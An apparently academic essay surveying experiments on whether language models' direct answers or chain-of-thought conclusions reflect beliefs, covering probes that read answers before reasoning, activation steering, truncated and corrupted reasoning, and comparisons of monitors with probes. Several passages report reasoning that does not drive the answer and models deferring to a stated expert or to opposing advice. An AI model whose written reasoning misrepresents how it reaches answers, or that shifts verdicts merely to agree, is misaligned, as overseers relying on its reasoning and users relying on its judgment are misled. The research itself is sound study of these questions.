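Let *x* be the number of questions that the model gets wrong directly and right after reasoning, and *y* the number that it gets right directly and wrong after reasoning. The gain in accuracy is *x* − *y* = 20, and the number of changed answers is *x* + *y* = 20 + 2*y*. The model gets only 20 questions wrong after reasoning, so *y* is at most 20, and the number of changed answers is between 20 and 60.

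| Questions out of 100 | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong directly, right after reasoning | 20 | 40 |
| Right directly, wrong after reasoning | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong both ways | 20 | 0 |
| **Answers that differ** | **20** | **60** |

If getting a question right directly were independent of getting it right after reasoning, 44 answers would differ. In general, if a model gets a share *p* of yes-or-no questions right directly and a share *q* right after reasoning, the share of answers that differ is at least the gap between *p* and *q* and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. Equal accuracies don't imply equal answers. If a model is right half the time both ways, its direct and reasoned answers could match on every question or on none.

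The two columns also differ in how far the reasoned conclusion can be trusted when it disagrees with the direct answer. In the first, the reasoned conclusion is right in all 20 disagreements. In the second, it is right in 40 out of 60, so always siding with it would be wrong in a third of the disagreements. Agolli's principle about when a self-assessment should prevail depends on a figure of this kind, which can't be calculated from overall accuracies. On questions with more than two possible answers, the model can also give two different wrong answers, and comparing accuracies doesn't reveal that change.

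Counting disagreements is still not enough, because some are due to chance. In the letter example, a randomly chosen direct run and a randomly chosen reasoned run give different answers 59 per cent of the time (0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20), but two direct runs differ about 45 per cent of the time, and two reasoned runs 32 per cent. Running each version several times is the only way to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the reasoning.

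### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

Early researchers found that chain of thought greatly improved performance on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) summarises later, more mixed results. Sprague and colleagues found that the gains were mostly confined to mathematical and symbolic tasks, and Stechly and colleagues found that more reasoning could make planning worse when the model had no way to check its plans.

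Recent results are similarly mixed. Ariel and colleagues held back one test, HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The typical gain on it was only 0.7 points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers tasks that involve the individual characters of a text. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 89.9 per cent of the time with thinking off and 88.6 per cent with it on. For Gemma4-31B, thinking made essentially no difference on the four tasks it had nearly mastered.

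The two Qwen figures are compatible with anything between 1.3 and 21.5 per cent of answers having changed. *SyntaxBench* provides some of the missing information for prompts with four worked examples. It reports a statistical test that uses only the questions the model got right in one mode and wrong in the other. The odds ratio is 27.5, which means that thinking turned about 27 right answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrected.

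Sometimes part of the difference between direct and reasoned answers is only formatting. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested whether Qwen3 models could assign standard disease codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking did not improve accuracy and often lowered it. But for one of the coding systems, around a fifth of the largest model's answers were invalid codes with or without thinking, and for some models thinking produced more invalid answers. An invalid code counts as an error, but it doesn't show that the model changed its view of the diagnosis.

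Bogdan tested which kinds of question models answer worse when they reason for longer. Seven models answered 45 questions at five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited. Some questions had definite answers, while others were uncertain, such as forecasts of one-off events or decisions in open-ended dilemmas. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95 per cent interval 7.7 to 25.5), but did not lower it on the matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the mid-sized and larger open models, in the same direction but less certain in the two frontier models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy on a dilemma depends on someone's standard for a good answer, so I read this as evidence that long reasoning can make answers worse by such a standard, not that the short answers were what the models really believed.

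Cappelen and Dever's argument from reliability therefore favours treating the reasoned conclusion as the model's belief in competition mathematics, but slightly favours the direct answer in the character tasks that Qwen3.6-27B got right more often without thinking.

### Questions without an agreed answer

When nobody can say which answer is right, as with the brother's diaries, researchers can only check whether and how the answers differ. In Madur's moral scenarios, where thinking changed few verdicts, the models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from a list that included utilitarian (roughly, judging acts by their consequences) and deontological (judging them by duties and rules). In every model, the label changed more often than the verdict, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. Reasoning might usually change a model's justification and not its verdict, but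 the labels were also noisier than the verdicts, differing among three samples from the same setting in 4 to 22 scenarios.

The small number of changed verdicts is also hard to interpret because the models reasoned at very different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that changed the fewest verdicts, used an average of 33 tokens for reasoning, about two sentences. Qwen3.5-397B, which changed the most, used 2,639. Claude may have changed few verdicts because its moral views are stable or because it hardly reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash changed as few verdicts as Claude while using 532 tokens, which is some evidence that length isn't the only factor.

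Madur also tested whether reasoning made verdicts more consistent. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without thinking and on one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one. By Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, that counts in favour of the reasoned verdicts. However, when Madur reworded ten other scenarios without changing their meaning, Claude and DeepSeek were consistent on all ten without thinking and on nine with it. Differences of one or two scenarios in ten are too small to be strong evidence either way.

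On 21 scenarios, at least one model disagreed with the others when answering without thinking. Thinking raised the average number of agreeing pairs on these scenarios from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, but it also led to disagreement on 4 of the 79 scenarios where the models had all agreed. Even a clear convergence wouldn't show that reasoning reveals the models' real views, since they may have learned the same standard arguments from similar texts.

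*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave Qwen models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. With thinking on, their economic score moved left by an average of 0.33 points (interval 0.18 to 0.56), which is small on an axis from −10 to 10. The models may still have changed many individual answers, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average, as they can in an accuracy score. The models also wrote a free-text response before the researchers extracted a choice, so the study doesn't compare reasoning with a bare answer.

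*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits a claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. It uses the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills another. With the original wording, GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, was often indecisive or refused to answer. With two other wordings, it favoured diverting the trolley almost every time. The reasoning models favoured it under every wording. Reasoning was therefore associated with more decisive answers, not more utilitarian ones, although the comparison is between different models rather than two settings of one model. The paper leaves open whether the models have an underlying disposition that some wordings obscure, or construct an answer each time from the text in their context. Audi's distinction between holding a belief and being ready to form one raises the same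 issue, and a change in the answers alone can't resolve it.

Reasoning also gives a model more text to work from, which might affect its choice regardless of what the text says. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested this in the two models that, under pressure, chose actions they themselves judged wrong. Before choosing, the models were asked in some runs to think about what was at stake, and in others to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it, within the same token limit. In both models, thinking about the stakes moved the choice further towards the model's own judgment than restating did, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length.

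For one of these models, OLMo-3, about a third of the effect came from just naming the relevant moral norm. Reasoning also made the wrong choice less common when there was no pressure, so it did more than undo the effect of the pressure. OLMo-3 rarely finished reasoning within the limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers had to force a decision from unfinished reasoning. When they allowed 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, the decision changed in four, and not always in the same direction. A model may therefore reach different conclusions on the same question depending on when it has to stop reasoning.

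### Judging sources with thinking on and off

Thinking can also leave a mistaken judgment almost unchanged. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a best estimate. In one version, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 75 per cent, based on 2,400 accounts. The analyst's message gave either a plausible margin of error (72 to 78 per cent) or one impossibly narrow for a sample of that size (74.97 to 75.03 per cent).

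Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

If the other three sources average 46 per cent, a model that answers 46 scores 0, and one that adopts the analyst's 75 scores 1. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with thinking on and off, on this scenario and similar ones about advertising and disease. They report that impossible statistics had nearly the same influence as valid ones in both modes, with scores within 0.03 of each other for every model. A separate test of prompts in the same paper showed a larger gap for Sonnet 4.5, 0.64 against 0.72, but the impossible statistics still kept most of their influence.

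Thinking changed some estimates but didn't correct the error. A detailed description of the analyst's method raised Qwen's score by 0.24 with thinking on and by 0.11 with it off.

The models could often recognise the error when asked about it. When they were shown only the retention claim and told to review it for statistical problems, every model tested identified the impossible margin in at least 95 per cent of reviews. They did much worse on the advertising example, which requires more specialised knowledge. They also criticised every valid claim they saw, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

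In one of Elga and Rayo's access tables, the rows for this case should be the tasks, not "direct" and "reasoned". The model can access the information that the margin is impossible when asked to review the claim, but mostly doesn't use it when asked to combine four estimates, with or without thinking. Agreement between a direct answer and a reasoned one therefore doesn't show that the model has used all the relevant information it has.

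### Answering and then reconsidering

All of these experiments use separate runs. When a reversal happens within one conversation, the first answer can also influence the second. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated that influence by hiding the earlier answer from the model.

The researchers asked the model Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude. In a second turn, they told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy, had answered the same question. This adviser was fictitious, and its answer matched Gemma's, differed from it or was blanked out. The researchers sometimes left Gemma's first answer visible and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer.

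Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. With no advice and its first answer visible, it never changed its answer. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although this added no new information about the city.

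Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model simply copies whatever answer is in the text. They used an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. The model then departed from the displayed answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent when the displayed answer was its own. The effect of a visible answer also depended on whose it was supposed to be. When they told the model that the visible latitude answer came from another language model, the effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

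This somewhat supports the idea that the first answer works as a commitment within a conversation. It is weaker support for calling the answer a belief, since beliefs should respond to evidence and here the model became more confident merely because it had already answered.

The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 0.80 confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

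(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. On average, when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A shift of that size would take it from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. A change of answer under challenge can therefore be an overreaction to disagreement, with no better judgment behind it.

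Gemma had to reply in a fixed form at both turns, so it never wrote out reasoning between its two answers. The experiment therefore shows how a visible first answer affects a second direct answer, but not what happens when the model reasons in between. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it replies, also tended to keep an answer it could see, so reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

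Researchers could test the letter model the same way. After it answers "yes", they would ask it to reason and answer again under three conditions: with its "yes" visible, with it hidden, and with it visible but attributed to another model. If it reached "no" in 80 per cent of runs when its answer was hidden and in 50 per cent when it was visible, seeing the earlier answer would be making it less likely to conclude "no". The third condition would show whether that was because the "yes" was its own.

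## Experiments on whether the reasoning settles the answer

A model that reasons about the letter and concludes "no" may already have been set to answer "no" before it started reasoning. In that case, its conclusion may only restate an earlier commitment. If the answer was still open, the model may have had no belief about the letter until it reasoned, which would fit the deliberative account of judgment.

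An answer that is "fixed in advance" may only be predictable, or it may have been decided before the reasoning began, and experiments often test only one of these. A careful person adding up a long restaurant bill will almost certainly reach the right total, but she doesn't know it beforehand, and she would get a different total if someone altered a price. Someone who has already chosen a car may read the reviews and buy it even if they are bad, so her choice is also predictable, but because she had already made it.

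### Cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that most later work builds on. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then interfered with the reasoning in two main ways.

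1. They cut it off after each sentence, starting from no reasoning at all, and made the model answer from what was left.
2. They had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, let the original model carry on reasoning from there, and asked for the answer.

If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning probably did little to produce it. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems. How often reasoning changed the answer did not track how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other set except algebra.

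On seven of the eight sets, reasoning also changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion weights than for the 175-billion one. In separate tests on addition, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Whether an answer is available before the reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

Planted mistakes are harder to interpret than cuts. A model that keeps its answer may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A model that changes its answer could still have had a belief at the start, since people can argue each other out of beliefs.

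### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model. They tested five fairly small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima using an iPhone), whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a claim about the order of some objects followed from a short description.

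Their probe works as follows.

1. Give the model a question followed by "Let's think step by step:" and record its internal state at the colon, before any reasoning.
2. Let it reason and answer. Sort the recordings by the answer it eventually gave, and average each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, **w** = (average for "yes") − (average for "no").
4. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the state at the colon lines up with **w**, and predict the answer from that.

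They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each model and task, they also replaced the model's reasoning on 50 questions it had answered correctly, using either three dots or a version altered to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Probe score | Answer changed, reasoning removed | Answer changed, flawed reasoning |
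|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, raising the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent.

On questions about anachronisms, the models' answers could be read before they reasoned and usually stayed the same when the reasoning was removed, but flawed reasoning changed them more than half the time. The models seem to have had an answer ready and to have been open to argument about it, as one would want with a belief.

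The logical deduction row contains a different surprise. The models kept most of their answers without the reasoning, although the probe could not read those answers well. They could have worked them out at the moment of answering, after the point where the probe looked. A weak probe result therefore doesn't show that a model needed its written reasoning. (These were all questions the model had got right, so they were probably easier than average.)

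### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

A clerk may be able to predict a judge's ruling before the judge has decided anything, so prediction alone doesn't show that a model has settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the state that their probe picked out also influences the answer. At every token after the prompt, they changed the internal state **x** to

**x** + α**w**

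where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They pushed the model towards the wrong answer on questions it had originally got right. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to **w**.

Pushing along **w** could flip more than half of the answers, and it always flipped more than the random push did. At high strengths, the random push flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, where the random push had little effect.

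The push might have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer in the ordinary way. Some outputs count against this. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest, so its answer changed while its premises stayed true. In other outputs the model invented premises that supported the new answer, which fits either explanation. Cox and colleagues rechecked 200 of the flipped cases and found 40 with true premises and an answer that didn't follow, 47 with false premises and an answer that did, and 108 with false premises and an answer that didn't. Those 108 look more like a failure of reasoning than like a commitment taking effect.

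The experiment is also limited because the push continued throughout the reasoning and the answer. It therefore shows that this direction affects the answer at some point, but not that the state at the colon had already determined it. Pushing only at the colon would test this more directly.

The results were also weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing along **w** flipped barely more answers than the random push. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models' answers depend more on what they write.

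### Recall questions and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the reasoning of two large models of this kind, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly asks for facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer by three methods:

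- a probe that combines the internal states from all the text so far, because probes that used a single token did little better than chance
- a forced answer, for which they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose
- a monitor, which was another language model that read the text so far and said which answer, if any, it had arrived at.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started around chance and improved together.

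Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast by measuring how fast the monitor's accuracy rises over the reasoning and subtracting how fast the probe's does. The difference between these two slopes is 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. It is easy to misread as the share of answers that the model had fixed in advance. Suppose the probe's accuracy goes from 0.85 to 0.95 while the monitor's goes from 0.45 to 0.95. If the whole of the reasoning counts as 1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the difference is 0.40. If both accuracies go from 0.30 to 0.80, the difference is 0.

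The figure would also be 0 if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by the same amount throughout, so it means little without the starting levels. Here, the starting levels support the same conclusion. The results for GPT-OSS are less clear-cut, at 0.435 on the easier test and 0.227 on the harder one.

Audi's distinction between a belief already held and a readiness to form one fits this contrast well. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. From start to finish, the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability of over 90 per cent. In 215 of 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence began at 90 per cent or more and stayed there. It is reasonable to say that the model already had its answer to these questions.

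But a probe's prediction can change even after its confidence is high. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as the model went through the options. The model's reasoning then took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe switched answers, so if the early prediction was the model's belief, the reasoning changed it.

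Whether a question counts as recall also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 performed near chance at the start of the reasoning and improved sharply only in the second half.

### A name the model is about to write

Reasoning often mentions several possible answers, and just before a model writes one, its internal state must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether probes might be detecting the next answer the model would mention rather than its final answer.

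They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several named candidates, and it solved 98.7 per cent of the puzzles with written reasoning. They found the place in each solution where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. There they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same type to predict the final answer. The first probe scored .966, where chance was .234, and the second scored only .221, where chance was .186.

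The probe could read final answers later, but mostly when the model was about to write them. Its score for the answer was .182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion, and .857 one token before. A high score this close to the answer is poor evidence that the model has just made a decision.

The probe may have scored only .221 because it was too crude to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial trace of the final answer to the internal states. With the trace at a tenth of full strength, the probe scored .317, so it would have detected a modest signal of that form. This check can't rule out that the model represents its answer in some other form.

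In an exploratory test, they also replaced the model's internal state just before it named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The next name changed to the substituted candidate in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in 0.5 per cent, so naming a candidate in passing evidently doesn't commit the model to giving it as the answer.

The order reversed when they moved to Qwen3-8B with thinking on, ordinary MMLU questions and a probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used. The final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the next option to be mentioned beat its own by 23. The final answer was well above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent.

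This reversal is consistent with a difference between recalling an answer and working it out, but it doesn't show that this difference is the cause, because the model, the task, the probe and the positions probed all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but failed because some of their probes did not train properly. Their objection has less force against Cox and colleagues, who applied their probe at a point usually several sentences away from the answer.

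### Restarting the reasoning

One can also measure how open an answer is without looking inside the model. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, took a model's reasoning on a mathematics problem, restarted it 50 times from each step, and counted how often it ended in the same answer as before. The effect of a step is

(share reaching that answer after the step) − (share reaching it before the step)

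In the letter example, 80 per cent of reasoned runs end in "no". Dwelling on the stiff greeting raises that share to 96 per cent, while dwelling on the private joke lowers it to 32 per cent. In a real example from a geometry problem, finding a sign error raised the chance of the eventual answer from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer was already the likely outcome at the first step and remained so. This was true of 1 to 3 per cent of wrong responses for Qwen3 models with thinking off, and 12.4 per cent for the smallest model with thinking on. So when these models reasoned to a wrong answer, they were mostly not restating an answer that was already likely at the start. With thinking off, the wrong answer often became likely in a single step, and this was more often the step that stated the final answer than any other type.

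By contrast, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent when the smallest model had thinking on. With thinking off, it rose from 25 per cent in the smallest model to 39 per cent in the largest. Du and colleagues describe the problems that drew such responses as effectively solved before the response begins.

That description goes too far if it implies that the model already has the answer. Restarting measures where the reasoning usually leads, and the person adding up the restaurant bill would also score close to 100 per cent before adding anything. Du and colleagues make a similar point about a strong model that always evaluates a long logical expression correctly. No step changes the model's chance of success, although it may need every step.

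In the letter example, a restart before any reasoning gives "no" 80 per cent of the time, while a direct question gives "yes" 65 per cent of the time. The first result suggests that the model was already headed for "no", and the second that it started from "yes". What a probe learns also depends on which answers it is trained on. Cox and colleagues trained theirs on answers that followed reasoning, so on questions like this one it would learn whatever predicts "no", while a probe trained on direct answers would learn whatever predicts "yes". When the two answers agree, as they do on most easy questions, the choice between them doesn't matter. To decide between them when they conflict, researchers would have to report results for those questions separately.

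The answer to a moral question is sometimes settled before the reasoning and sometimes during it. The social acceptability questions in Cox's experiment had readable answers from the start, but they included items as easy as "Keeping things clean". Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 accounts of personal conflicts that people had judged. In 58 per cent of its responses, at least one reasoning step lastingly shifted the probability of the final verdict by more than 10 percentage points. When they added one sentence to the prompt saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, this share fell to 15 per cent, and the model's rate of agreement with the supposed expert rose from 37 to 95 per cent.

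### Calling the direct answer a belief

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the probabilities of a model's direct answers as its "internal beliefs". They measure the strength of a belief by the entropy of those probabilities, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and, after scaling, 1 when all *n* answers are equally likely:

−(1 / log *n*) × Σ P(answer) log P(answer)

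The letter model's 0.65 and 0.35 give 0.93, a very weak belief. A model that said "yes" 99 times in 100 would score 0.08.

Wan and colleagues studied Mistral-7B most closely and found that it tended to keep its strong direct answers after reasoning, whether they were right or wrong. For these questions, the reasoning was shorter, concentrated on the answer it ended up supporting, and did less to rule out the others. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people, who look for evidence that supports what they already think.

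Wan and colleagues concede that a model's beliefs are impossible to measure, and use its direct probabilities as a proxy. The best justification for the proxy is that it behaves somewhat like a belief, because it predicts how the model will reason and how firmly it will resist a contrary argument. To test resistance, they gave one model another model's reasoning on questions where that reasoning contradicted the first model's direct answer. On common-sense questions, Mistral followed the other model's reasoning 51 per cent of the time when its own direct answer was strong and 83 per cent when it was weak.

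However, one thing can predict another without influencing it. If two students have read the same textbook, one student's quick answer will predict the other's essay. Likewise, the features of a question that produce a confident direct answer could also produce reasoning that favours that answer, without any belief guiding it. A model's resistance to contrary reasoning is better evidence because the reasoning came from another model, but that resistance need not be bias. The model may be confident because it knows the answer, in which case it should reject a bad argument. To show that the state behind the direct answer drives the reasoning, one would have to change that state and see the reasoning change, as Cox and colleagues partly did.

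The proxy is hardest to defend when the entropy is high. A direct answer with a probability of 0.4 among five options may be a guess, in which case there is no belief for the reasoning to confirm. So Wan and colleagues' results give some reason to call strong direct answers beliefs, but very little reason to call weak ones beliefs, such as the letter model's "yes".

### How far the text can move a verdict

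Written reasoning can also override a model's own leanings almost completely. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ambiguous questions that 100 people had each answered, often disagreeing. Most asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of seven reasoning models received the others' reasoning as well as its own. About 99 per cent of the variation in accuracy came from which model had written the reasoning, rather than which model read it.

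The reasoning barely changed how the model ranked the other options. On one set of questions, the reasoning text accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in how well a model's ranking of the options matched people's, while which model was answering accounted for 71 per cent. A model could therefore take its first choice from the reasoning while its own leanings still determined how it ranked the rest.

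Halfway through the reasoning, the text accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy on that set. This rose to 65 per cent nine-tenths of the way through and 99.5 per cent at the end. Reasoning of this kind usually ends by stating its conclusion, so the models may largely have been adopting a stated answer, whatever the argument for it. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found so little of the resistance that Wan and colleagues report, since the reasoning in Wan's experiments did not always state a conclusion outright.

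A model that simply adopts the conclusion in front of it might reject that conclusion once the text is removed. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) come close to testing this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They had Qwen3-8B reason about 500 factual questions, of which it got 23.2 per cent right, and then asked the same model whether each answer was correct. It judged 57.8 per cent of the answers correct when shown only the answers, and 88.0 per cent when shown the reasoning too.

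The model rejected about two in five of its own reasoned conclusions when shown them without the reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with treating those conclusions as the model's beliefs, and easier to explain if they are beliefs of the instance, which has the reasoning in its text. Asking whether an answer is correct invites doubt, which may explain part of the effect.

Reading Qwen's reasoning made stronger models more critical. Claude Sonnet 4.5's approval rate fell from 43.0 to 18.8 per cent when it saw the reasoning, and its verdicts became more accurate. It apparently used the reasoning as evidence to check. But reading reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much more capable model, made every judge that Tu and colleagues tested more likely to approve wrong answers.

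## Experiments in which a model reasons one way and answers another

In eleven of its reasoned runs, the letter model argues for one answer and then gives another. This is the pattern closest to akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgment. Researchers have looked for similar conflicts in games, logic puzzles and advice to users, and they often say the model knows what to do but fails to do it. That is true only if the model still holds its earlier judgment when it acts. It may instead have copied the wrong item from its own text, followed a habit from training, or failed to use what it wrote.

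### The knowing–doing gap

In a bandit task, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it doesn't know. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave language models a version with coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward around that button's fixed average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

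A standard method for this, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button the value

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The agent then presses the button with the highest value. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for an untried button, so the method tries every button once before it repeats any.

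Schmied and colleagues ran the model Gemma 2 27B on 64 such tasks.

1. They told it to write down the UCB method, compute the value of every button, and choose accordingly.
2. They computed the true values themselves. The reasoning counted as "knowing" if the model gave the highest value to the right button, even if its arithmetic was slightly off.
3. They scored "doing" from the button it pressed. The choice was *optimal* if that button had the highest value of all, *greedy* if it only had the highest value among the buttons already tried, and *other* if it was neither.

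The reasoning was correct in 87 per cent of steps. The model made the greedy choice in 58 per cent and the optimal choice in 21 per cent. The last two figures seem to be shares of all steps, because the paper also reports that 64 per cent of the choices after correct reasoning were greedy. If so, correct reasoning led to the optimal choice only about a quarter of the time.

By these definitions, a greedy choice can differ from the optimal one only while some button is still untried. Every greedy choice was therefore the same mistake of pressing a familiar button when the method required a new one. In the example that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma gives green a value of 1.47, blue 1.17 and the untried buttons infinity. It then writes that green has the highest value, and presses green. Its action follows from its stated conclusion, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers.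 The scoring still counts this as knowing because it is based only on the numbers.

In this example, Gemma never judges that an untried button would be better, so its choice doesn't go against its better judgment. It even argues that green's value is "high enough to warrant another try". Some of the other steps may contain a real conflict between conclusion and choice, but the scoring doesn't distinguish them from steps like this one.

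A habit of staying with whatever has worked would explain the result at least as well. In ordinary play with ten buttons, the same model tried only about 65 per cent of them in 50 presses. When the researchers made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB method. Copying seems to matter more in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. It chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time when given histories padded with repeats of one action, compared with 14 per cent for the 27B model.

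Schmied and colleagues measured the gap only in Gemma 2 27B. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B. The model reasoned correctly in 13.7 per cent of steps, and chose the right option in 41.6 per cent of those. Random choice would be right 33 per cent of the time, so the model showed little sign of reasoning correctly or of acting on its correct reasoning. After it was trained to draft a plan before acting, the figures rose to 16.5 and 50.3 per cent.

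The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "knowing–doing gap" in a different sense, for a model's failure to carry out an algorithm that it can describe correctly or even write as working code. This failure is a lack of ability, so it isn't akrasia, which requires that the agent could have followed its judgment.

### Stated conclusions and final answers

Researchers can easily misidentify a model's conclusion and so wrongly find that the model acted against it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker. When a simple program searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", their actions seemed to contradict their conclusions in 22 to 26 per cent of the decisions it could read. But the reasoning often mentioned several moves, and the program often picked the wrong one. When the models had to state their decision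 on a labelled line before acting, the rate fell to 0.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The models departed from their reasoning at an earlier point. Wang had Haiku write down its chance of winning, the chance it would need to break even, and a rule for comparing them. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the break-even chance at 0.167, and wrote a rule to raise if the first exceeded the second by more than 0.05. It then called, which was the more cautious move, because its hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and 99.5 per cent of these errors were on the cautious side, whereas poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions.

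Haiku did what it had concluded it should do, so this isn't akrasia. It may never have accepted the rule as binding, and it gave a reason for making an exception. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, which suggests that it had partly treated the rule as advice. The remaining errors were still overwhelmingly on the cautious side, so a habit of caution could explain them.

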